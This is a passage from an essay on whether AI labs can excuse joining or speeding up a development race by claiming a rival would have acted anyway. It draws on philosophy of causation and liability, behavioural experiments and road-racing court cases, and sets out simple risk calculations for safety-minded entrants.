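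Fairness might explain the fault in cases where participation doesn't. If several companies have stayed out of the race because they think it dangerous, an entrant takes advantage of their restraint, whether or not its own entry changes anything. But Garrett Cullity's version of the fairness argument, which Nefsky examines, applies only once some people have started to do what everyone ought to do. So if nobody is holding back, an entrant isn't exploiting anyone's restraint.

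Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, proposes that an act can help to bring about a result without making a difference to it. She separates causal contributions that make progress towards the result from superfluous ones. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference*, she suggests that an act can help if, at the time, the result might still fail to occur partly because too few people act that way.

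This test gives different results at different stages of a race. In the early years, when investors were unsure about AI and a race might have died out for lack of competitors, each entrant could help establish it, even if there later turned out to be more than enough entrants. By the time a dozen rich companies are racing, one more can't help establish the race, though it may still speed it up. The test is lenient toward E because F was certain to step in, so there was no danger that the fifth place would stay empty, and it would be lenient toward a bandit with a reliable replacement for the same reason.

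In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo objects to Nefsky's account. The difficulty is explaining why helping matters if the result will be the same whatever I do. A critic of the labs could answer that founders can't be certain what the result will be, but that answer again relies on Kagan's appeal to small chances.

### The letter that got lost in the post

The legal philosopher Victor Tadros approaches the question through self-defence. He asks who is liable, meaning who can be harmed to stop a threat without being wronged. His draft paper *Causation, Culpability and Liability* compares three people. Veronica and Wilma each write to a hit man, Kev, telling him to kill Dan at noon. Veronica's letter arrives and Kev sets out to find Dan, but Wilma's gets lost in the post. Irene is an innocent bystander.

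Suppose Dan can save himself only by forcing one of the women to stop Kev, which will injure her. Tadros thinks Dan should choose Veronica over Wilma, because Veronica caused the threat. If Veronica is out of reach, he should choose Wilma over Irene, because Wilma tried to have him killed. So causing a threat and being culpable each make a person more liable, even without the other.

On this view, a lab whose rivals didn't notice it enter the race is like Wilma. If entering was reckless, the lab is still more at fault than a company that never entered. If someone has to pay to make the race safer, the lab should pay before that company but after the labs that set the pace. The comparison with Wilma exaggerates the lab's guilt, because she wanted Dan dead and the lab was at most careless about a risk.

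To make the story fit E, suppose Wilma's letter had arrived an hour after Veronica's, so that Kev would have come for Dan even if Veronica had never written. It's hard to believe that this would make Veronica less liable, or that she could tell Dan to look for someone else because she had made no difference. If a waiting substitute doesn't reduce Veronica's liability, F's application doesn't obviously reduce E's.

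Some philosophers think Tadros gives causation too much weight. Veronica and Wilma did the same thing with the same intention, and their cases differ only because of the postal service. Anyone who thinks luck can't affect what people deserve to bear will say Dan should toss a coin between them. Tadros answers that if Kev succeeds, Veronica will have killed Dan while Wilma will only have let him die, and that the duty not to kill is stricter. This answer persuades only those who already accept the distinction between killing and letting die.

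Others think Tadros gives causation too little weight. He quotes Jonathan Quong's view that bad motives make a person blameworthy but don't affect her rights unless she violates someone else's. On that view, Wilma would be no more liable than Irene. But Christie argues in *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm* that causation shouldn't be required for liability. Christie's summary of the paper for Justice Everywhere explains that many soldiers in an unjust war don't causally contribute to it, so the requirement would protect them from attack even while they were fighting.

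Being liable to bear a burden is different from losing an excuse, but both depend on how someone's earlier conduct affects what they can later demand from others. These cases make it hard to argue that a lab that changed nothing must have done nothing wrong. Tadros also thinks that people can acquire duties without being at fault. If a tornado blows a man down a well towards someone at the bottom, then to avoid crushing that person he should accept a worse injury than a bystander would have to. A lab that blamelessly sped up the race may likewise have a stronger duty than others to help slow it down.

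### Filling a role that someone else would fill

Employees of AI labs can say more truthfully than anyone else there that someone else would do their job. The legal philosopher John Gardner describes two parts of morality that conflict here. One concerns the difference we can make to the world. The other requires us not to take part in wrongs, even those that other people will commit anyway. Employees can answer the first demand well by pointing out that they are replaceable, but this doesn't answer the second.

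Arthur Applbaum's *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999) discusses the extreme case of Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who worked for Louis XVI, then beheaded him, and later beheaded many of the revolutionaries. If Sanson had resigned, someone else would have taken his place. Applbaum argues that a role ordinarily can't give people moral permission to do what would otherwise be wrong. If so, the fact that someone else would soon fill the role doesn't settle whether the act is permissible.

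Defenders of professional roles can reply that a barrister may argue for a client she suspects is guilty because a prosecutor opposes her, a judge presides, and this arrangement tends to produce fair verdicts. An AI lab could similarly say that competition tends to serve the public. But that defence depends on the rules of the competition. If racing makes every lab cut its safety testing, the competition works against the public and so doesn't justify the labs' roles in it.

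Griffin, Green and Welie apply this literature to AI developers in *Excuses, excuses* (2025). They draw on Applbaum's work on adversary roles and on Dennis Thompson's "problem of many hands", where so many people contribute to a decision that none of them seems responsible for it. They conclude that it is morally unjustifiable for the market to let developers be unthinking about their own responsibilities. Yet developers in the studies they reviewed did see themselves as responsible for more than their role. They lacked a strong professional community to scrutinize their choices, and often worked in places that made it hard to act on their values.

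*The Ethical Agency of AI Developers*, an earlier paper by the same authors, draws on interviews with 40 developers. Interviews can show how developers understand their position, but not whether a developer who resigned would have been replaced, or by whom. The lack of a professional community also affects whether a developer would be replaced. A doctor who refuses to take part in torture can expect her profession to condemn any colleague who replaces her, which makes a replacement harder to find. If developers all assume they are replaceable, they have less reason to build a profession that would make them harder to replace.

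### How people behave when they can be replaced

Economists have tested whether people act worse when their own choice is unlikely to matter. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech offered participants money to agree to the killing of a mouse. In one condition, each participant decided alone about one mouse. In the other, eight participants decided at the same time about eight mice, all of which died if even one person agreed.

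A significantly larger share of people agreed to the killing when they were in groups. The researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment about charity, where the effect grew when participants repeated the task. They also asked participants how likely their own choice was to be decisive, and found that these beliefs were a main reason for the difference.

The participants had good reason to think they would probably make no difference. A person in a group of eight is decisive only if the other seven all refuse, which happens once in 128 times if each has a 50% chance of refusing. But the rule also makes the outcome much worse, even if nobody becomes more willing to kill. With the same 50% chance, half of the mice survive when people decide alone. In the groups, all eight people must refuse for any mouse to survive, which happens once in 256 times.

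In *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (2023), Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir studied the excuse that a competitor would step in. In some situations, a participant could prevent a selfish but profitable action by refusing to take it. In others, another participant could then take the same action. People did not use the excuse when a social norm classed the action as immoral. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else could do so in their place.

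If AI developers and founders behave as the participants did, they should find the excuse especially tempting, because their industry has no settled norm against joining a race to build dangerous AI. A clear norm might weaken the excuse without making anyone less replaceable. However, the participants, like the players in the AI race experiment, could win only small sums and had no staff or critics to answer to.

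Neither experiment can show whether the excuse is sound. If people stole more often in the dark, that would not make theft in the dark acceptable. The participants in Falk's groups were probably right that their choices would change nothing, but the experiment measured how they acted on that belief, and they stood to gain money by finding it convincing. People can have selfish reasons for believing something true, so this temptation does not make the excuse unsound. It does justify asking anyone who profits from the excuse for better evidence, such as proof that F existed and that the investor would have funded it.

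Glover saw a related danger that people who believed his position would use bad arguments about making no difference to excuse terrible behaviour. According to the Pomona notes, one solution he discussed was to let only a few people know the principle. A lab that publicly uses the principle as an excuse can't keep it to a few people, because its rivals and their investors can then use the same excuse.

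## Joining a race rather than starting it, and how much of the excuse is left

Labs enter a race one after another, and each can see what the earlier ones have started. A lab that joined late can ask to be judged less harshly than the first, because it didn't start the race and probably added less to it. In the waiting-time calculation, for instance, the second lab brought the date forward by ten years and the fifth by only one.

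A critic can answer that a lab joining the race knew more than the one that started it. A motorist who speeds along an empty road may not expect another driver to take it as a challenge, but a driver who pulls out to chase him should expect a race. The founders of the second lab may likewise not have expected the first to react, while the founders of the fifth could read about the pressure to race in the newspapers before they chose to face it.

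Both points are fair, and which matters more depends on the prior-fault rule. Under a contribution rule, the joiner's smaller effect strengthens its excuse, but under an exposure rule, such as the one that defeated Hasan's plea of duress, its knowledge weakens that excuse.

### Races on public roads

American courts have ruled on car races in which one driver crashed and the other denied responsibility. In a Delaware case, two coworkers, Ronald Bierczynski and Robert Race, were driving to work in separate cars. Cecil Rogers, who was driving toward them, testified that they came down a hill almost side by side at 55 or 60 miles an hour in a 25 mile-an-hour zone. Robert Race lost control and hit Rogers's car, which had stopped. Bierczynski stayed in his lane and stopped about 35 feet short of the collision without hitting anyone.

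In *Bierczynski v. Rogers*, the jury found both drivers liable, and the Delaware Supreme Court agreed. Herrmann (1968) wrote that everyone who races on a public road is liable to an outsider injured by the race, whichever car hit him, because each racer has "induced and encouraged" the other's wrong. He didn't ask who started the race. He also thought it didn't matter whether the drivers were technically racing, since a driver who keeps speeding to stop someone overtaking is doing much the same thing.

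Michael McFadden, a driver in Iowa, made the same "anyway" reply. In April 1980, Matthew Sulgrove came off a motorway in Des Moines too fast, hit a kerb and skidded. He was still speeding when he came up behind McFadden, an acquaintance, who was driving at between 40 and 47 miles an hour. McFadden changed lanes to block him. The two then drove "head to head" at an estimated 70 to 75 in a 40 zone, until Sulgrove lost control at about 80 and crossed into the oncoming traffic. The crash killed him and Faith Ellis, a six-year-old passenger in another car.

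McFadden's car hit neither of the other cars, but the trial judge convicted him of involuntary manslaughter for both deaths. On appeal, he argued that Sulgrove had been driving recklessly before they met and would have crashed anyway. Allbee (1982), in *State v. McFadden*, rejected this argument for the Iowa Supreme Court but kept the but-for test. Allbee held that the trial judge could reasonably find that competition had made Sulgrove drive faster and more recklessly, and that he would not have crashed without it.

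This answer would work against many labs, because a rival that was already hurrying may have hurried more once it had competition. But it depends on the evidence. McFadden's expert tried to show that Sulgrove was already driving at 80 before reaching McFadden, and the court held only that the trial judge was free to discount the expert's calculations. If the judge had believed the expert, McFadden would have had a much better case.

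Pennsylvania's highest court had been more lenient in 1961. Leroy Root and Lewis Hall had raced for several miles at up to 90 miles an hour when Hall swerved into the oncoming lane to overtake, hit a truck and died. A jury convicted Root of involuntary manslaughter. In *Commonwealth v. Root* (Jones, 1961), the court reversed the conviction because criminal homicide requires a more direct causal link than a civil claim for damages, and nothing Root did had forced Hall to swerve. Jones contrasted this with a case in which a racer cut sharply in front of another car and forced it off the road.

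Justice Eagen dissented. He thought Root had helped create the danger, and that trying to overtake is a normal reaction to being in a race. Allbee also disagreed with the decision, arguing that defendants are protected enough if the prosecution must prove that they were reckless and that the harm was foreseeable.

Root's acquittal helps a lab that critics blame for a disaster at a rival company, because the rival chose to release its model, just as Hall chose to overtake. It is less help to a lab that needs an excuse for its own release. Jones thought the evidence would amply support convicting Root of speeding and reckless driving, and did not suggest that Hall's racing excused either offense.

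### Who proposed the race

The lower court's decision gives the fullest account of how Root and Hall came to race. Woodside (1959), in *Commonwealth v. Root*, reported that the two men had been drinking with colleagues and left in separate cars at about three in the morning. Hall suggested a race to the next town. Root refused and followed him slowly through a village. Then Hall waved him past, and both accelerated.

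None of these courts decided its case by asking who had proposed the race. Root had turned the race down once, but Woodside upheld his conviction anyway, reasoning that Root's participation had made the race possible and that Hall's recklessness was no defence. Jones mentioned that Root "accepted the deceased's challenge", but his reasons for acquitting Root would have applied equally if Root had proposed the race. In Iowa, Sulgrove was the first to speed and McFadden the first to block, and Allbee attached no importance to the order.

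This is partly because each race had only two drivers. A challenge doesn't become a race until someone accepts it, so the person who accepts does as much to create the race as the person who proposes it. Neither Root nor Hall joined a race that was already under way. The courts came closest to addressing a late joiner with Herrmann's general rule, which covers everyone who takes part and would presumably include a third driver who joined a mile down the road.

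The courts also didn't need to ask whether taking part was a fault, because racing on a public road has almost no benefit that could justify the danger. Herrmann could therefore treat it as negligent even though Delaware had no statute against it. A lab can say it had a much better reason to join than the drivers did.

### The joiner that expected to be safer

A joiner's strongest argument is that entering wasn't a fault, because the joiner was more careful than the labs already racing.

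One participant in an online debate about Anthropic imagined an employee who puts the risk of catastrophe at 15% if Anthropic is first to build artificial general intelligence and 30% if another company is. These figures are only an illustration, but they help to show what the argument requires. They seem to halve the risk, but the lab can only do that if it is certain to win. Suppose it has a one-in-four chance of winning and its entry makes its rivals hurry, which raises their risk by *x* percentage points:

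1. Without the lab, the risk is 30%.
2. With the lab, it is 0.25 × 15 + 0.75 × (30 + *x*), or 26.25 + 0.75*x*.
3. This is below 30 only if *x* is less than 5.

So entry lowers the total risk only if it raises the rivals' risk by less than 5 percentage points. In general, if *p* is the lab's chance of winning and *g* is the gap between its risk and theirs, the limit on that increase is *g* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

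| The safer lab's chance of winning | Rise in rivals' risk that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.7 points |
| 1 in 4 | 5 points |
| 1 in 2 | 15 points |

A lab can improve its chance of winning by racing harder, which raises the limit on *x* but probably also raises *x* itself. If racing makes the safer lab careless too, the limit falls. If that lab has a one-in-four chance of winning and its own risk rises as much as its rivals', its entry helps only if the rise is less than 3.75 percentage points.

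The calculation also assumes the race ends when somebody wins. If the safer lab wins but there is still an even chance that a rival will build a system later, at the original 30% risk, the chance of avoiding both disasters is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%. This raises the total risk if the safer lab wins from 15% to almost 28%, and a rise of only 0.75 points in the rivals' risk would cancel the benefit. To rely on the larger figure, the lab needs a reason to think its victory would stop the others or make them safer, such as a plan to win regulation that would bind them.

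Some critics reject this kind of calculation. They argue that a lab may not build something that could kill everyone only because others would build it more dangerously, just as nobody may commit one murder to prevent two. The comparison is inexact, because the murder victim is worse off than if the killer had refused, whereas a lab that really lowers the total risk lowers it for everybody. But the people at risk never agreed to let the lab make this decision, and they have only the lab's word that its figures are right.

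### Replacing a careless lab or adding a careful one

The 5-point limit applies to a lab that adds to the number of competitors. If the lab replaces a careless one, its entry need not put extra pressure on the others. Suppose an investor is determined to fund a fourth lab, and the only other applicant would have a 30% risk, like the three existing labs. By taking the money, the safer lab reduces the total risk from 30% to 26.25%.

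A founder is seldom sure whether a new lab will displace a careless one or simply add to the race. If the chances are even, the founder can tolerate a rise of up to 10 points when the lab is an addition, because half the time there will be no rise. A lab that relies on the chance of displacement should be able to name the careless lab it expected to displace and explain why the investor wouldn't have funded both.

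Displacement can also weaken a joiner's excuse for racing. If the new lab's founders were the most careful people at a rival, their departure may leave that rival less careful, and the added risk is part of *x* even if the rival never speeds up. A founder who compares the two labs' safety teams should therefore remember that the rival's team was better before the founder left.

### What the founders could have known

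Suppose a safety-minded lab expected to raise its rivals' risk by 2 points, but actually raised it by 8. It expected its entry to lower the total risk from 30% to 27.75%, but the total rose to 32.25%. That increase alone doesn't put the founders at fault, because recklessness and negligence depend on what they knew or should have known when they acted. If 2 points was a reasonable estimate, their decision was justified even though it turned out badly.

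By the same standard, founders who entered the race expecting to raise their rivals' risk by 8 points were at fault, even if the rivals hardly noticed.

Founders can easily deceive themselves about such figures, since they want to start the company. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders argues that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit and a review by independent parties. He suggests that benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be enough, but ten times might be. Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years, on teams preparing for AI systems smarter than people, and resigned after losing trust in its leadership.

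With the forum's figures and a one-in-four chance of winning, the safer lab's benefit is 0.25 × 15, or 3.75 points, and the harm is 0.75*x*. For the benefit to be at least ten times the harm, *x* can't exceed half a point. Very few labs that expect to compete at the front could promise to affect their rivals so little.

Saunders's margin is probably too strict a test of whether founders were at fault, because founders could fail it even with good evidence that they would reduce the risk by a third more than they increased it. But a lab with a slim expected benefit has little room for error. Saunders thinks that some Western labs would handle dangerous technology more responsibly than others, but that the size of the difference is uncertain and could change. If the real gap between the labs is 5 points instead of 15, the limit on *x* falls from 5 points to 1.7. A careful founder would have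 tried the calculation with a small gap before entering the race.

### Staying in and speeding up

A good reason for entering a race doesn't justify everything a lab does afterwards. If a lab later releases a model early to overtake a rival, that is a new decision, and the founders can't excuse it with their original estimate if they have since learned that the estimate was wrong. If the early release makes rivals hurry, the lab has helped create the pressure it will cite when it releases its next model.

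The same applies to a lab that started the race. It may be able to show that somebody else would have started it within months, but this doesn't show whether anybody else would have made a particular release early three years into the race.

The road cases also help with the question of when a lab has stopped racing. McFadden said he had begun to slow down before the crash. Allbee answered that a late attempt to withdraw doesn't break the chain of causation, because at 80 miles an hour Sulgrove would have had less than ten seconds to react. Allbee quoted an Oregon decision that a racer can't turn off his liability "like a light switch". The outcome might have been different if McFadden had slowed to a normal speed and Sulgrove had noticed but carried on.

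A lab that wants credit for slowing down should do so openly and early enough for its rivals to respond. Anthropic announced its six-week delay publicly, so its rivals could at least take it into account. A lab that quietly postpones one release while buying more chips for the next gives its rivals no reason to slow down.

A lab can slow down without closing. Saunders thinks it's unrealistic to expect a lab to send everyone home, but suggests it could work on making existing models more reliable instead of building more capable ones. He also recommends that labs write down in advance the conditions under which they would stop racing. If a lab later claimed that it had to race, the claim would be easier to check, because critics could see whether those conditions had arisen and what the lab did.

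He also warns labs not to "race your own shadow", that is, not to race because they assume, without checking, that the competition is close. A follower that has caught up by copying the leader may be unable to overtake it. If the leader speeds up to escape such a follower, the pressure comes partly from the leader's own work, and the leader had more freedom to slow down than the measured gap suggests.

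### Losing the excuse, keeping it or keeping part of it

Suppose a lab was at fault for joining the race, and one of the four missing weeks of testing was lost because it joined. The lab is responsible for none of the four weeks if prior fault has no effect on its excuse, and for all of them if prior fault destroys the excuse. On a middle position, it might be responsible for the week lost because it joined and excused for the other three.

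In most civil cases, a defendant is either fully liable for a loss or not liable at all. The legal philosopher Alex Kaiserman defends the middle position in *Partial Liability* (2017), arguing that a defendant should be liable only to the degree that his wrongdoing contributed to the loss. He bases this on corrective justice, the idea that civil claims exist to make wrongdoers repair the wrongs they have done.

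In one example in the corrected text of *Partial Liability*, two causes have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. Dividing each by their total of 1.1 gives shares of about 0.82 and 0.18. If Kaiserman is right, a court doesn't have to choose between ignoring a small contributor and making it pay for everything.

Kaiserman takes a similar approach to criminal law. He suggests making it a crime to contribute to a harm, whether directly or through another person's actions. The judges in Root's case had to either convict him of killing Hall or acquit him. Under Kaiserman's proposal, they could have considered a lesser charge of contributing to Hall's death. This approach suits AI labs because they mostly affect the race by influencing their rivals' decisions.

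One difficulty is that a party's share depends partly on other people. In Kaiserman's example, the stronger cause's share would fall from 82% to 50% if the weaker cause were also at 0.9, even though the stronger cause itself would be unchanged. Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, calls this "proportionality luck". A lab could benefit from it by joining the race alongside a much more reckless lab. Bernstein also argues that the leading theories of causation can't capture the causal differences that matter for moral judgment, so even a precisely calculated share may not measure those differences.

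A more basic objection is that an excuse can't be divided according to how much each party contributed, as a court can divide a debt of £100. On a view that H. L. A. Hart made influential, it is fair to blame people only if they had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. Causing a quarter of the pressure doesn't mean a lab had a quarter of an opportunity to avoid it. If the lab could easily have stayed out, it had a fair opportunity to avoid all four weeks of pressure, however small its share. If staying out would have been very hard, causing a large share doesn't prove that it had a fair opportunity.

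This objection is convincing for the own-interest plea. A lab that recklessly chose to enter the race should lose that plea entirely, no matter how much it contributed to the race. But evidence that the choice was difficult, for example because its founders had misleading information about the race, can reduce the lab's blame.

It is less convincing for the third-party plea. The lab had no opportunity to avoid the danger that others had created, but it could have avoided adding to that danger. In this example, fair opportunity and causal shares therefore lead to the same conclusion, that the lab can plead the three weeks that others removed but not the time it removed itself.

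Shares of responsibility are harder to apply when the lab claims it had to release a model to stop a careless rival, because the lab either releases the model or doesn't. If releasing it was the least bad choice, the lab should go ahead, but it escapes less of the blame for having had to make that choice. It might, for instance, owe a quarter of the cost of repairing the damage. If the model causes a catastrophe that nobody can repair, paying a share of the cost has little practical value, which is a good reason to judge the lab's earlier decisions before it releases the model.

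### Four labs in the same race

Suppose a company works on advanced AI alone and tests each model for twelve weeks. Four more labs then enter, one after another. All five now test for eight weeks, and each of the four newcomers cites the race as its excuse for releasing a model it admits is dangerous.

For each of them, a judge should ask what the lab did earlier, whether that was a fault given what it knew, and how it affected the pressure the lab now cites. The judge must also check that the excuse would hold if the lab had no prior fault. If the lab could safely have tested for longer, the excuse fails regardless of what it did earlier.

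The lab that started the race entered for profit. Its founders told investors that the established company was slow and easy to beat, and testing fell from twelve weeks to ten. Years later, the starter learned that the next lab had already hired staff and would have entered four months after it anyway. This limits the difference the starter made, but it still can't plead its own interest as an excuse, because it set off the race and its founders knowingly took that risk when they had no idea anyone else was coming.

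The starter's third-party plea survives only in part. Testing fell by two weeks when it entered, which is half of today's shortfall. Without the starter, the others would still have raced, and testing today might be eight and a half weeks, only half a week longer than it is. That half-week is the better measure of what staying out would have achieved today. But the starter actually caused the first cut, just as Suzy's rock broke the bottle, so we shouldn't use the smaller figure to measure what it did. There is still reason to reduce what it owes for the later years, when the others would have been racing without it.

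The fast follower entered four months after the starter, also for profit, and took half a week off everyone's testing. It took off another half week by releasing a model early to get ahead. It didn't start the race, but it chose to enter when the pressure was already visible, so it loses the own-interest plea. It is responsible for one of the four missing weeks, and half of that week didn't come from joining, because it could have joined without releasing early. A court that applied the contribution rule strictly would probably consider a quarter substantial and reject the third-party plea altogether. On the graded view, the follower keeps about three-quarters of that plea.

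The safety-minded joiner entered next. Using the forum's figures, with a one-in-four chance of winning, it estimated that it would raise its rivals' risk by 2 points. It showed the estimate to outside experts, who thought it reasonable. But the leaders sped up to stay ahead of it, testing fell by another week, and their risk rose by 8 points. Since the joiner's entry was justified by what it knew, prior fault doesn't weaken either of its pleas at this stage, even though it made the race worse.

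Once the lab learns about the 8 points, it has to decide again. It can't undo its entry, so it should compare staying at the front with dropping back. If it stays, the total risk is 0.25 × 15 + 0.75 × 38, or 32.25%. Suppose dropping back would cut its chance of winning to 5%. The total risk would then fall only if the rivals' risk fell below about 33.2%, so dropping back would have to undo almost 5 of the 8 points. If its rivals would keep racing at the same speed, the lab has a good reason to stay. If they would relax, staying is a new fault, and the lab starts to lose its excuse at that point.

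The small lab that joined the race last went unnoticed, and testing stayed at eight weeks. If it entered recklessly, it can't excuse its racing as protecting its own interests under a rule that denies this excuse to anyone who recklessly exposed themselves to the pressure to race. Its fault in entering doesn't weaken the excuse that it raced to protect others, since its entry made nobody else less safe.

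But its third-party plea is weak for another reason. A lab too small to affect the race is usually too small to save the world from a careless winner, so evidence that it made no difference to the race also makes it harder to show that the world needs it to keep racing. Even if the lab is as careful as the safety-minded joiner, its 1% chance of winning lowers the total risk by only 0.15 points. It would struggle to justify releasing a dangerous model for so small a benefit.

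| Lab | Own-interest plea | Third-party plea |
|---|---|---|
| Starter | Lost | Reduced, perhaps by half |
| Fast follower | Lost | Reduced by about a quarter, or lost under a strict contribution rule |
| Safety-minded joiner | Untouched at entry, then lost if it unjustifiably stays in | Untouched at entry, then reduced if it unjustifiably stays in |
| Late minor entrant | Lost if it entered recklessly | Untouched by prior fault, but weak |

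The fast follower keeps more of its third-party plea than the starter does, mainly because it did less damage, not because it joined later. If its early release had cut testing by three weeks, it would have deserved a harsher verdict than the starter. A lab can also speed up a race without being at fault, as the safety-minded joiner did, but that lab had to know a good deal about its likely effect on its rivals before it entered.

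### Errors that are easy to make

The thought of a substitute easily sways people's judgments of responsibility, which depend on what could have happened as well as on what did. *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) studies how the ease of replacing someone affects these judgments. A lab can therefore make itself look less responsible by describing a likely replacement in detail, even if there is little evidence that one existed.

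| Error | Sign of it |
|---|---|
| Accepting a substitute without evidence | The lab tells critics that anyone could have done its work, and tells investors that nobody else could |
| Answering for the wrong decision | A critic objects to this year's release, and the lab explains why it was founded |
| Counting only the benefit of winning | The lab compares 15% with 30% but gives no estimate of its chance of winning or its effect on rivals |
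| Judging entry by hindsight | The case for or against the founders relies on events they could not have foreseen |
| Dividing blame by the number of labs | A lab's share falls whenever another lab enters, though its own conduct and effect are the same |
| Mistaking a follower for a threat | The lab cites a small gap but never asks how much of the rival's speed comes from copying |
| Giving credit for a late or secret slowdown | The rivals didn't know about it, or had already committed themselves |

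Critics make mistakes too, and the most common is probably to conclude, as the *Enron* tribunal did, that a party has lost its excuse just because it influenced the crisis. A critic who reasons this way will treat the safety-minded joiner and the fast follower alike, and can't tell a founder what she should have done differently. Another mistake is to treat a lab's admission that it affected its rivals as proof of recklessness, when the lab may have estimated the effect honestly and entered for good reasons. If critics punish every such admission, labs will stop making the estimates or keep them secret, and it will be harder to tell which labs were at fault.
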